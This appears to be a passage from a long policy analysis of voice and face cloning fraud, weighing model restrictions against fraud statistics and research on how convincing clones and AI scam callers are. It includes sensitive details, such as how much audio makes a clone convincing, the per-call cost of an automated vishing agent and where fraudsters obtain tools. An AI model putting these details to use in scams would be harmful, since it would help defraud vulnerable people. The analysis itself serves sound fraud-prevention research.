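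The argument is strong for voice cloning today. At least 18 models are already available, so a nineteenth would help a fraudster very little unless it were much better or much easier to use. By the same reasoning, blocking one of many sources removes little risk, so the argument also counts against restrictions on commercial services.

However, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The first convincing free voice model presumably made a difference, and each improvement since then has looked minor by comparison with the last. A developer who only compares a new release with last month's tools may never find a reason to hold one back. Marginal risk also depends on what other developers do. Open developers can correctly point out that a commercial service will clone a voice for $19 a month, and the company selling it can correctly point out that free models exist, so either could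 use the other as an excuse to do nothing. If the commercial services all introduced serious checks, the marginal risk of the free models would rise.

Companies still have reasons to restrict a model when others are available. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source software complicates matters but thought it was worth pushing American companies to do better.

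The first reason to restrict a model is to delay its misuse, which helps only if others use the time to prepare. OpenAI spent part of the three years after it built Voice Engine urging banks to stop using voices to identify customers, and it showed policymakers what was coming. But ElevenLabs was selling voice clones from early 2023, so OpenAI's caution can't have delayed fraudsters by much.

Skill and convenience probably matter more. Someone who couldn't set up an open model can use a website that clones a voice after an email sign-up. However, criminals also sell ready-made products built on open code, which reduces the website's advantage.

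A commercial service's records lead to a person only if the company checked the customer properly, and an open model leaves no such records. Police could therefore benefit when fraudsters use a commercial service with good records, and a company that turns away every suspicious customer may push some of them towards tools that nobody can trace. That is a poor reason to let fraud go ahead, but it means a company might sometimes do more good by reporting a suspected fraudster than by just closing the account.

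### What restrictions cost honest users

Restrictions also affect people who have no intention of deceiving anyone, most clearly those who have lost their speech or are about to. Microsoft suggested that VALL-E 2 could generate speech for people with aphasia, a language impairment usually caused by brain damage, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away the ability to move and speak. It has not made the model available to them or to the public.

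The better consent checks don't work for people who have already lost their speech. OpenAI requires the speaker to read a set sentence word for word, and ElevenLabs' Voice CAPTCHA requires a live reading. A man who has lost his speech to ALS can't do either, even if his family has hours of home video that a model could use to recreate his voice. A rule that would have protected Sharon Brightwell's daughter would exclude him, because an automatic check can't easily tell his own old recordings from a stranger's.

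Restricting models to approved uses can also exclude people. A speech aid has to say whatever its user types, so it wouldn't fit the Azure category for voices whose words the customer decides in advance. Age limits affect a smaller group. ElevenLabs prohibits cloning a child's voice, which protects children from impersonation but also stops a child with a degenerative illness from saving their own voice there.

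Companies can reduce these burdens by having staff examine unusual cases. OpenAI's first partners included Livox and the health system Lifespan, so selective access can reach patients. But those patients depend on a company choosing the right partner, and on that partner operating where they live. For someone outside such a programme, a free model on a relative's computer may be the most practical option, and removing free models would take it away.

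Language is another source of unequal access. OpenAI's consent sentence is available in 16 languages, but not in Turkish, which has more than 80 million speakers. PatientDesk AI built its own model partly because the leading models were trained mainly on English and Chinese speech. Developers in that position depend on open model designs and parameters, and a rule that kept these from fraudsters would also have kept them from PatientDesk AI.

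Most honest users may lose very little, though. In July 2026, the version without voice cloning in Microsoft's VibeVoice collection had about 649,000 downloads, compared with 35,000 for the older model. Downloads don't equal people, and the newer model is also smaller and easier to run, but the gap still suggests that many developers want a good artificial voice and don't mind whose it is. Restricting cloning mainly burdens the few who need one particular voice, which makes exceptions for patients more practical than they would be if every customer wanted one.

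### How many fraudsters are refused?

The earlier calculation used an invented value of one half for *d*, the share of cloned-voice attempts in which a restriction denies the fraudster the tool. The evidence suggests the true share has been lower.

Keeping VALL-E 2 private did not take a tool away from anyone, so any benefit must have come from delay. OpenAI and Microsoft Azure probably refuse almost every fraudster who applies, but few are likely to apply when other services ask for less. For the services that sell to the public, suppose fraudsters had spread evenly over the six products that Consumer Reports tested, and only Descript's check had stopped them. Then *d* would have been one-sixth, and with the other invented values unchanged, the restriction would have prevented about seven frauds out of 1,280 instead of 22.

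Even one-sixth is probably too high for March 2025. Some fraudsters were already using free models, and those who preferred a website could use one other than Descript. Descript's records of refusals wouldn't include either group.

If all the commercial services adopted strict consent checks at once, *d* would rise to the share of cloned-voice frauds that rely on those services. That share could be large, because these services are the easiest tools to use. If it were 0.8, and 60% of the people refused still found another source, as in the original example, the checks would prevent about 35 frauds. If 90% found one, because the free models were good enough and easy enough to use, the checks would prevent about nine.

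Stricter checks at every commercial service would therefore help, most of all with people who can't or won't set up a model themselves. But better free models reduce this benefit every year, even if no company changes its rules. Hassan's questions to ElevenLabs are currently the most direct way to estimate *d*. If the company can count the clones it blocked before anyone could use them and those it discovered afterwards, it can at least estimate how often its checks failed.

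## How much fraud uses a cloned voice or face?

The number of frauds that use a cloned voice or face limits how much fraud a restriction can prevent. The calculation in the second section assumed that one impersonation attempt in ten uses a clone (*a* = 0.10). Nobody has measured the real share, but police forces and pollsters have recently begun to count frauds in which the victim mentions artificial intelligence.

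### The FBI's first count

The Internet Crime Complaint Center is the FBI's service for reporting online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, was the first to count complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 of them among 1,008,597 complaints, or 2.2%. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. The shares vary widely by type of crime:

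| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | All complaints | Share of complaints | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 72,984 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 24,688 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 23,159 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 89,129 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
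| Technical support | 574 | 47,794 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 32,424 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 24,768 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise means breaking into or imitating work accounts to redirect payments. The FBI's definition extends to virtual meetings, so it would cover the Arup fraud. Confidence fraud includes distress calls like the one to Sharon Brightwell.

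Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the money lost in complaints that mention AI. It also explains why their average loss is so high, at $39,900 compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100.

Impersonation is central to four of the types in the table: confidence and romance fraud, fake technical support, government impersonation and business email compromise. There were 128,145 complaints about these four types, of which 1,595 (1.2%) mentioned AI. Those 1,595 complaints accounted for 1.1% of the $6.9 billion in reported losses from the four types.

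The share of impersonation complaints that mention AI may be slightly higher than the FBI's published tables show. About 40% of the complaints that mention AI do not appear under any crime type in those tables, compared with 24% of all complaints. If the missing complaints were spread across crime types in the same way as the rest, about 1.6% of impersonation complaints would mention AI.

Complaints about government impersonation rose 87%, from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025. Even if AI caused all 260 of the complaints that mention it, they would explain less than 2% of the rise. AI could have caused most of the rise only if nearly all the victims failed to notice it. They could easily have missed a chatbot's help with an email or a text message, but limits on voice models would not prevent that use of AI.

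The numbers for business email compromise are too small to show much. The 135 complaints total $30 million, and one more fraud the size of Arup's would nearly double that.

The FBI puts losses to distress calls, the crime people most associate with voice cloning, at only a little over $5 million. It is unclear from the FBI's wording whether this covers all distress scams or only those involving AI. If each victim lost $15,000, as Brightwell did, the total would represent about 330 cases. Many families probably never file a complaint, but even losses ten times as large would equal only about 5% of reported losses to confidence and romance fraud.

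### What a mention of AI tells us

The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the category covers much more than cloned voices and faces. The FBI's examples include chatbots that write emails in a chief executive's style, invent romance profiles or keep up thousands of conversations with possible investors. A complaint about a worthless trading program sold as AI would also count. Extortion and harassment accounted for 2,527 of the AI-related complaints, more than the four kinds of impersonation fraud combined.

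Victims can also suspect AI where there was none. Because voice cloning has had a lot of publicity, a parent may assume that a convincing call used it. Detectives in Brightwell's case had not confirmed that anyone used a clone, but her complaint would still count as AI-related if she mentioned one.

Other victims don't mention AI even though the fraudster used it. Investment fraud complaints that mention AI account for $632 million in losses, out of more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall. The FBI believes this gap shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, but we would see the same gap if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

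How often victims fail to notice a clone probably depends on whom it copies. Parents who get a call that sounds like their daughter sobbing will eventually speak to her and learn that she never called. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office. These victims know that somebody imitated a person, even if they can't tell whether it was software or an actor. But people who see a film star recommend an investment on social media can't ask the star about it, and may never learn that the video was fake.

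The FBI did not record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024, so its 2025 figures have no baseline for judging whether fraud involving AI is becoming more common.

### Asking people directly

Surveys reach victims who never contact the police. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February of that year, with funding from banks, phone companies, Meta and others. Gallup defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, and excluded card fraud and identity theft unless the fraudster had tricked the victim personally. About 6% of adults said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, which would be 15.1 million people nationally.

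Respondents described 472 scams that had happened to them or someone in their household, and said 12% of these scams involved AI or a deepfake (a realistic fake video, image or recording). That is more than five times the FBI's share. The 12% figure comes from fewer than 60 cases, and with Gallup's margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 17%.

A rough calculation suggests the two sources measure different things. If 12% of Gallup's 15.1 million victims encountered AI, that is about 1.8 million people. If 7% of them filed a complaint, the rate at which scams in the survey were reported to federal law enforcement, there would be about 127,000 complaints. The FBI counted only 22,364 that mention AI.

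Part of the gap probably comes from how each organization collected its data. Gallup gave respondents a list of features and asked which ones their scam had included, whereas the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if it mentions AI. A list reminds people of details they would have left out, but it can also lead them to guess. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. It also offered "AI or a deepfake" as a single answer, so the 12% includes chatbots as well as cloned faces.

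The survey also suggests that a clone would be of little use in most scams. When Gallup asked whom the scammer had pretended to be, the most common answers were a technical support worker (19%), a bank employee (15%), someone in government, politics or law enforcement (14%) and a financial adviser (13%). Fraudsters in these roles rarely need to copy a particular person, though they might use a synthetic voice to hide an accent or make more calls.

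Official data also overrepresent large frauds, because victims report them more often than small ones. Victims reported 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey to the Federal Trade Commission (the main consumer protection agency) or federal law enforcement. They reported 3% of those that cost less than $125, 11% of those that cost $125 to $1,999, and 20% of those that cost more. If fraudsters mostly use clones to go after large sums, complaints to the FBI would exaggerate how common cloning is among all scams.

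Estimates of total losses also vary widely, but this has little bearing on AI's share. Gallup estimated 2025 losses at about $68 billion, with a range of $33 billion to $114 billion because a few very large losses strongly affect the average. The Consumer Federation of America instead scaled up the FBI's figures to get $148.2 billion, of which $6.3 billion was AI-enabled, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). AI's share is still 4.3% because this method multiplies all the figures by about seven.

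### Counts in other countries

British police also count reports in which victims name AI as a factor. These rose from 193 in the year to March 2025 to 956 in the year to March 2026, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, according to Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*. Most of the growth may be real, but Britain changed its reporting system during that time. The new service collects more detail, and police warned that the change makes comparisons with the previous year less reliable, according to The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*. That warning concerned hacked accounts, but collecting more detail could easily raise the count of AI cases too.

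Even after the increase, the £9.6 million in AI-linked losses was 0.3% of the £3.2 billion that British victims reported losing to fraud that year. Investment fraud alone cost them £2.4 million a day in 2025, according to Report Fraud, so a year of AI-linked losses is equal to four days of investment fraud.

Investment fraud was also the largest category among the British AI cases. Victims typically described a video of a well-known person praising an investment. One invested after seeing a celebrity's video endorsement on social media, watched a fake platform display profits, and only later found warnings that the video was probably AI-generated. Some victims believed that criminals had used a copy of their voice to get past telephone banking security, in which case the clone would have deceived the bank's system rather than a person.

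Very few frauds reach the British police. The Office for National Statistics estimates from a household survey that there were 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. About 3 million involved a loss, which was under £250 in 70% of cases. In the largest group of British frauds, criminals use stolen card or account details without ever dealing with the victim, according to the National Assessment Centre (2026), a government body that assesses crime threats. A cloned voice or face is little help when there is nobody to persuade, so *a* is a share of impersonation fraud, not of all fraud. The centre expects criminals to use cloned voices and deepfakes more, but finds that so far these tools have improved existing frauds rather than created new ones. It gives no estimate of how many frauds involve them.

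Hong Kong has the most conservative count. In June 2024 a legislator cited a study claiming that deepfake scams there had increased tenfold in a year, according to a Hong Kong government record. The security chief replied that police knew of three since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* (2024). Police recorded no deepfake scams between January and May 2026, out of 11,565 technology crimes that cost victims HK$2.07 billion, according to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026).

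A single successful deepfake can raise deepfakes' share of the money lost to fraud from nothing to 2% or more, and the share can fall back in a year without one. In the largest fraud of the first nine months of 2025, scammers used a deepfake to pose as someone the victim knew and redirected transfers of virtual assets worth HK$145 million. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports 32,142 frauds and HK$5.64 billion in losses for that period, so this one case accounted for 2.6% of the losses. Arup's HK$200 million loss was about 2.2% of the roughly HK$9.2 billion that Hong Kong lost to fraud in 2024, a total published by the city's Anti-Deception Coordination Centre.

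Singapore does not count frauds that use a cloned voice or face. In April 2024 a minister told parliament that police had received some reports of alleged voice cloning but "the number is not high", according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Trend in Number of Artificial Intelligence Voice-Cloning Scams* (2024). In July 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs said in a written answer that it still did not track AI impersonation because identifying AI-generated content usually takes a detailed forensic examination, which many investigations don't need and which may not settle the matter. The countries that do publish figures rely mostly on what victims believe happened.

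### The $40 billion forecast

The most widely quoted figure is much larger. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Companies that sell protection against deepfakes repeat this figure. One of them, the detection software maker DuckDuckGoose, describes the $12.3 billion as 2023 losses to "deepfake-enabled financial crime" on its page *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime*.

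Deloitte's forecast of fraud losses from generative AI in 2027 starts from a figure close to the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime in 2023, with or without AI. Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's data for its exposure to generative AI, then assigned each a growth rate under three scenarios, based on past trends and its staff's professional judgment. This is a reasonable way to make a rough forecast, but none of the inputs measures how often fraudsters use AI.

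The forecast has been fairly accurate as a prediction of total losses. At Deloitte's rate of 32% a year, losses would have reached about $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But losses grew faster between 2020 and 2023, from $4.2 billion to $12.5 billion, and cheap voice cloning was not widely available for most of that time. Continued growth at a somewhat lower rate is therefore weak evidence that AI is driving it. The complaints that mention AI could explain at most 11% of the increase in losses between 2023 and 2025, even if AI was essential to every one of those frauds.

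Deloitte's forecast for email fraud looks less accurate. In its "aggressive" scenario, losses to email fraud that uses generative AI reach about $11.5 billion by 2027. Reported losses to all business email compromise, with or without AI, were $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Even if AI were involved in all of the 2027 losses, the total would have to almost quadruple in two years to match the forecast.

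### A range for *a*

The statistics cover frauds that succeeded, or at least that somebody noticed, while *a* is a share of attempts. If using a clone makes a fraud more likely to succeed, clones make up a larger share of successes than of attempts. In the invented example, clones were used in 10% of attempts but in 15.6% of successful frauds.

The share of successful frauds that use a cloned voice or face is also the largest share that restricting access could prevent, because a perfect restriction would make everyone who uses a clone give up and so prevent exactly those frauds.

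The lowest plausible share is about 1%, because the FBI's data give 1.2% to 1.6% for impersonation fraud and some of those complaints are about chatbots. The highest figure from any of these sources is Gallup's 12%, which also includes chatbots and covers scams that involve no impersonation. Both figures would be higher if they counted clones that victims never noticed. The share seems more likely to be near the bottom of the range, because so many impersonators pose as officials or employees whose voices the victim doesn't know.

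The table converts three possible shares into values of *a*, keeping the example's other invented values. The last column uses the example's imperfect restriction, which cut off half of the tool's users, most of whom found another source.

| Share of successful impersonation frauds that use a clone | *a* | Prevented by a perfect restriction | Prevented by the restriction in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
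| 1% | 0.6% | 12 of 1,205 | 1 |
| 5% | 3.1% | 61 of 1,224 | 7 |
| 12% | 7.6% | 151 of 1,260 | 17 |

The invented value of 10% therefore favored restrictions. With values of *a* in this range, 88% to 99% of successful impersonation frauds would happen even if every voice and face model disappeared. The imperfect restriction would prevent at most 17 of about 1,260 frauds.

Frauds that use a cloned voice or face may make up a larger or smaller share of losses than of cases, so the most that restrictions could prevent may differ between the two. In American impersonation complaints, the shares are almost the same, at 1.1% of losses and 1.2% of complaints. In Hong Kong, a handful of cases made up 2% to 3% of all fraud losses in a bad year.

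Investment fraud is the main reason to expect a higher figure. It has the largest AI-linked losses in the American data and the most AI-linked reports in the British data, where victims commonly describe a fake video of a public figure. Some American victims described chatbots, so the 7.3% of investment losses that the FBI links to AI doesn't come only from cloned faces. Still, the data suggest that a service could prevent more losses by refusing to copy famous people than by protecting only private individuals, unless fraudsters make the video with another tool.

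All of these figures cover 2025 or the months around it, and the tools are improving. The FBI's next annual report should allow the first comparison between two years under the same definition.

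## Do cloned voices and faces make fraud more successful?

The calculation in the second section used invented success rates of 2% for attempts with a cloned voice and 1.2% for attempts without one. The difference, p1 − p0, is how much fraudsters' success rate would fall if they couldn't get the tool and carried on anyway. To measure it, researchers would have to make the same call to similar people, using a clone of someone they know for half of them and an ordinary impostor for the rest. Few ethics committees would allow that with real money, so the evidence comes from listening tests, staged scams and police records, each of which covers part of the question.

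### Can people tell a clone from the person?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool. They played clips averaging about five seconds to 604 people who had no reason to know the speakers. About half the listeners heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking in both.

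| The two clips | How often the typical listener answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| One real speaker, twice | 100% |
| A real speaker and that speaker's clone | 83% |
| Two real speakers with similar voices | 11% |

The last row is the experiment's closest match to a gang using an accomplice instead of a clone. The gap between 83% and 11% is good evidence that a clone is much better at passing for a particular person. However, these listeners had just heard a genuine recording they could compare the voice with. A frightened mother has only her memory, and sobbing hides much of what makes a voice recognisable, so an accomplice would probably do better on a real distress call than the 11% suggests.

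The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A caller posing as a bank employee needs to sound human, but not like anyone the victim knows. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that fifty British listeners judged as human 72% of real voices, 70% of clones and only 39% of generic voices, which ElevenLabs' software had generated without copying anyone. A fraudster might therefore clone a stranger's voice just to sound more natural.

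Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of clean speech and edited breaths and other noises out of all the clips. Gangs often have less audio. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* cites a 2026 study in which one open model's clones lost about 31% of their likeness to the speaker when the sample shrank from 7.7 to 5.5 seconds. The article estimates that a clone needs 10 to 60 seconds of clear speech to stay convincing for a whole call.

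Generic voices may also sound more human when they read a scam script. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote "um" and "uh" into fake calls about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, and had people and software read them. Most listeners mistook six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. With only 22 listeners and two synthetic voices, the study is too small to show how common such mistakes are.

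People haven't become better at telling fake speech from real as the technology has spread. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people and compared them with results from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, going from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so listeners now suspect genuine voices more often. That could make fraud harder even for impostors who use no software, since victims may dismiss a human actor as a deepfake. It would then lower the success rate without cloning (p0) as well as with it (p1).

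### Familiar voices and live video

All of these listeners were judging strangers' voices. People who know a voice well seem to judge clones of it less favorably. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones and recordings of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about the same, while 47 strangers tended to prefer the clones. This suggests that experiments with unfamiliar speakers overstate how convincing clones would be to a parent.

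Familiarity can also mislead. In a study that CREST describes, one listener thought the speaker was an "idiot" and concluded that he must really be Donald Trump. Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people about deepfake scams for *Experiencing Deceptive AI* and found that most relied on familiar voices and the social situation without checking. They more readily believed imitations of people they knew moderately well. A senior manager, whom employees see in meetings but don't know closely, fits that description better than a daughter does.

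Faces are at least as hard to judge as voices. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake face photographs, and in many of them untrained people did little better than guessing. Results for video vary more. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which viewers of talking faces barely beat chance, and a larger one in which people identified fake political speeches at least 80% of the time. Viewers may know how a politician talks and what that politician would never say, and a finance clerk might know the same about a boss.

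Live face swaps have a weakness that recorded ones don't, because the software has to cope with whatever happens during the call. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested this in 108 live sessions in which six people impersonated 24 others, using random requests, such as turning the head or covering part of the face, to expose the swap. But it measured how well automated detectors did with these challenges, not whether a colleague on the call would notice anything. Police believe the Arup employee was watching a recording, so he probably had no live swap to test.

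### Do people do what a synthetic caller asks?

People who fail to notice a fake may still not send money. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the few tests on people who did not know they were in a study. The researchers phoned 3,000 employees of Arizona State University with recorded messages about tax or pay problems that asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. They randomly divided the employees into ten groups and varied the caller's number, accent and story, and whether a computer or a human read the message.

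Caller ID was the factor the researchers singled out as making a significant difference. For one group, the screen showed "W-2 Administration", an invented department named after an American tax form. The computer voice predates modern cloning, so the comparison with a human reader is weak evidence about today's software. However, some people told the researchers that a foreign accent had added to their suspicions, according to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019). A synthetic voice could remove that clue without imitating anyone.

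Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested ViKing, an automated caller that could hold a conversation. ViKing transcribed what the person said, used a language model to write a reply and spoke it in a ready-made ElevenLabs voice. The 240 participants played secretaries at a fictional company and took three calls each. In one call, ViKing posed as a colleague or business partner and tried to get a password, a Social Security number or the chief executive's phone number.

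ViKing got the information from 124 of the 240, or 52%. It succeeded much less often when the researchers had warned people beforehand. Of those told only to be professional, 77% gave the information away, compared with 33% of those told that the company had already been the victim of such calls. No human callers tried the same trick, so the experiment provides a value for p1 but not for p0.

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) describes experiments in which voice agents completed scams on real websites, including bank transfers. The researchers played the victims themselves and were deliberately gullible, so the experiments tested whether software could carry out the steps of a fraud, not whether it could persuade anyone.

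*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with human operators. For a week, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances, one of whom was secretly a language model. On the last day, each acquaintance asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the participants (about ten people) and the humans persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

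The humans were university staff with six hours of training, so professional scammers would probably have done better. The humans also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app. Most importantly, the researchers allowed only text, and the AI's advantage came from being attentive and always interested, not from a copied voice.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the study that most closely matches the call Sharon Brightwell received. Seven pairs of relatives or friends took part in fake scam calls. One person in each pair answered a call that appeared to come from the other's number and heard the other's cloned voice. The researchers found the combination "highly persuasive", especially for family emergencies. But they interviewed participants rather than calculating a success rate, and because the cloned voice always came with a trusted number, the study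 can't separate their effects. In the Arizona experiment, caller ID was persuasive even without a familiar voice.

| Experiment | What the target heard or read | Number of people | Result | Human impostor for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Recorded synthetic or human voice, no one they knew | 3,000 | Caller ID made a significant difference | Yes, but with an old speech synthesiser |
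| Figueiredo and colleagues | Synthetic voice, no one they knew | 240 | 52% gave information | No |
| Gressel and colleagues | Text only | 22 | 46% complied with AI, 18% with humans | Yes |
| *You Creep! It Really Worked!* | Clone of a relative or friend | 14 | No rate | No |

To estimate p1 − p0 for a distress call, a study would need to compare the clone from the last row of the table with a human impostor, using a sample closer in size to the one in the first row.

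### Why laboratory rates are too high

Staged calls succeed far more often than real ones. Calls made through iSpoof, the number-faking service, offer a rough comparison from the year before voice cloning became cheap. As calculated earlier, reported victims were about 2.4% of the people in Britain who stayed on the line for more than a minute. If only one victim in five reported the fraud, the true rate would be about 12%, still less than a quarter of ViKing's 52%. On the same assumption, the rate would be 0.7% of all the British calls, including those nobody answered.

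The people ViKing called had agreed to answer the phone and be helpful, and the secrets they gave away were invented, so nothing stopped them from giving up the password to finish the task. Real victims lose their own money and usually have to do something difficult to hand it over, such as going to a bank.

Targets can also check the story. Of the 116 participants who didn't give ViKing the information it requested, 48 put it off, for example by suggesting an email or a call to a colleague. A real gang would then have had to answer the email or call again. Longer conversations were also slightly less successful, perhaps because people had more time to become suspicious.

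Volunteers who finish a study are also a selected group. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled in the WhatsApp experiment left before the end. The researchers asked the others to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying after the first message.

Listening tests are biased in the opposite direction, because participants know that some of the clips are fake and concentrate on finding them. Barrington and colleagues point out that people may be less attentive in ordinary life and easier to fool. A victim is therefore probably more likely to miss a clone than the listening tests suggest, but less likely to obey the caller than the staged calls suggest. Even after correcting for both biases, we would not know how much of the caller's success depends on the clone.

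### More calls per worker

Software can also increase fraud by letting each worker contact more people, even if no single call is more convincing. Figueiredo and colleagues calculated that a successful ViKing call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly they had warned people. At both ends of that range, the cost per call, successful or not, was about 38 cents. If only about 0.14% of calls succeeded, as reported for iSpoof, each success would cost about $270, compared with an average reported loss of about £10,000. Automated calling could therefore be profitable even if it were much less persuasive than a human caller.

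This advantage comes mainly from the language model that writes the replies. ViKing used stock voices, so a consent requirement for voice cloning would not have affected it. Scammers who clone a particular relative's voice would lose much of the advantage, because that method doesn't suit mass calling.

Most of the labour in romance and investment scams is typing, which would continue unchanged without voice models. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, many of them victims of trafficking. In a division of about 300 staff that they mapped in Myanmar, 87% found targets and built trust through text messages. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT, mainly to translate or polish messages or draft replies. The work was not fully automated, partly because forced labour still cost less than commercial AI services.

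### Frauds that were impossible before

Faking a video call from an executive the victim recognises would have been nearly impossible without face swap software. According to Arshad, the Arup employee put aside his early doubts because the people in the meeting looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. Without the fake faces, that attempt's chance of success (p0) would probably have been close to zero.

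But we can't infer a success rate from one case. Failed video-call scams rarely make the news, so we don't know how many attempts gangs needed to deceive one employee. A gang without the software could also have emailed another company from a hijacked account. Such emails come from the real address and can continue a real conversation about an invoice, so the criminal doesn't need to imitate a face or voice. In the FBI's count, very few complaints about business email compromise mention AI.

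Targets of romance scams sometimes ask for a video call to check that the person in the photographs exists. Scam compounds now routinely use face swaps for these brief calls, but Gressel and colleagues found that some operators use a human stand-in instead. The software probably saves them the trouble of finding someone who looks right, but the calls were already possible without it, and p0, the chance that the scam succeeds without the software, is well above zero.

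### Distress calls without a clone

In July 2026 a man posing as a doctor called an 80-year-old woman in Kühlungsborn, on Germany's Baltic coast, and said her granddaughter had caused a fatal accident and needed €30,000 for bail. A woman claiming to be the pensioner's daughter then took over, and sounded so much like her that the pensioner went to get the money. On the way she happened to meet her grandson, who called the police. Notebookcheck notes that nobody checked whether the callers had used a voice clone. The doctor's story may have done much to convince her, because she was already expecting a family member in trouble when she heard the second voice.

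German police recorded 4,798 such grandparent and shock calls in 2025, down from 6,658 a year earlier, while losses rose to €49 million. We would expect this pattern if gangs were researching families and cloning voices. But losses to callers posing as police officers rose by two-thirds in the same year, to €49.5 million, and those callers don't need to sound like anyone the victim knows. Better choice of targets could explain both increases without any cloning.

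Police also recorded three successful shock calls in one afternoon in April 2026, all in Russian to Russian-speaking pensioners in Bavaria. Notebookcheck takes the callers' flexible answers as proof that they were human. This inference is weaker now that software like ViKing can hold a phone conversation, but the gang still quite likely employed Russian speakers.

Neither the German figures nor the FBI's can give a success rate for emergency calls, with or without a cloned voice, because police hear about the calls that worked and some of those that nearly did, but seldom about the people who hung up at once. The iSpoof estimate was possible only because police had a count of the calls, and it mostly covers callers who posed as banks and similar bodies. None of the experiments above measured how often a sobbing accomplice succeeded before cloning existed.

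### How large is the advantage?

There is no defensible range for p1 − p0, because nobody has measured both p1 and p0 for the same fraud. The difference must also vary between frauds. When the caller claims to be from a bank or a tax office, a clone offers little more than any natural-sounding voice, so the difference is probably close to zero. For a distress call it is probably positive, given how rarely listeners confused two similar speakers, but we don't know its size. For a live or recorded meeting with a known executive, it may be nearly as large as p1.

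The missing number matters less than it seems, because the previous section estimated what share of *successful* impersonation frauds use a clone. If clones were far more effective than anything else, that share would already reflect it. We can therefore rewrite the formula to give the part of those frauds that a restriction prevents:

**Share of clone frauds prevented = d × [(1 − s) × (1 − p0/p1) + g × p0/p1]**

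With the invented values from the second section (*d* = 0.5, *s* = 0.6, *g* = 0.1), this is 5% if a clone adds nothing and 20% if the fraud always fails without one. The table shows these limits multiplied by each of the three shares considered earlier.

| Share of successful impersonation frauds that use a clone | Prevented if the clone adds nothing (p0 = p1) | Prevented in the original example (p0 = 0.6 × p1) | Prevented if the fraud fails without it (p0 = 0) |
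|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.55% | 1% |
| 12% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

Uncertainty about p1 − p0 changes the result fourfold, and uncertainty about how common clones are changes it twelvefold. Even with the most favourable values in the table, the restriction prevents about one successful fraud in 40, because 60% of the blocked fraudsters in the example get the same tool elsewhere.

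## Where do fraudsters get these tools, and what happens when a supplier is cut off?

The calculations so far assume that 60% of fraudsters who lose a cloning tool find another, and nobody has counted how many do. But investigators have traced some of the people who sell these tools and tracked where money went after a criminal marketplace closed.

### What criminals buy

A fraudster who wants a fake voice or face can sign up for a commercial service, run free software on their own computer, or buy a product made for criminals. Products made for criminals are often commercial services or free software sold under a new name with technical help.

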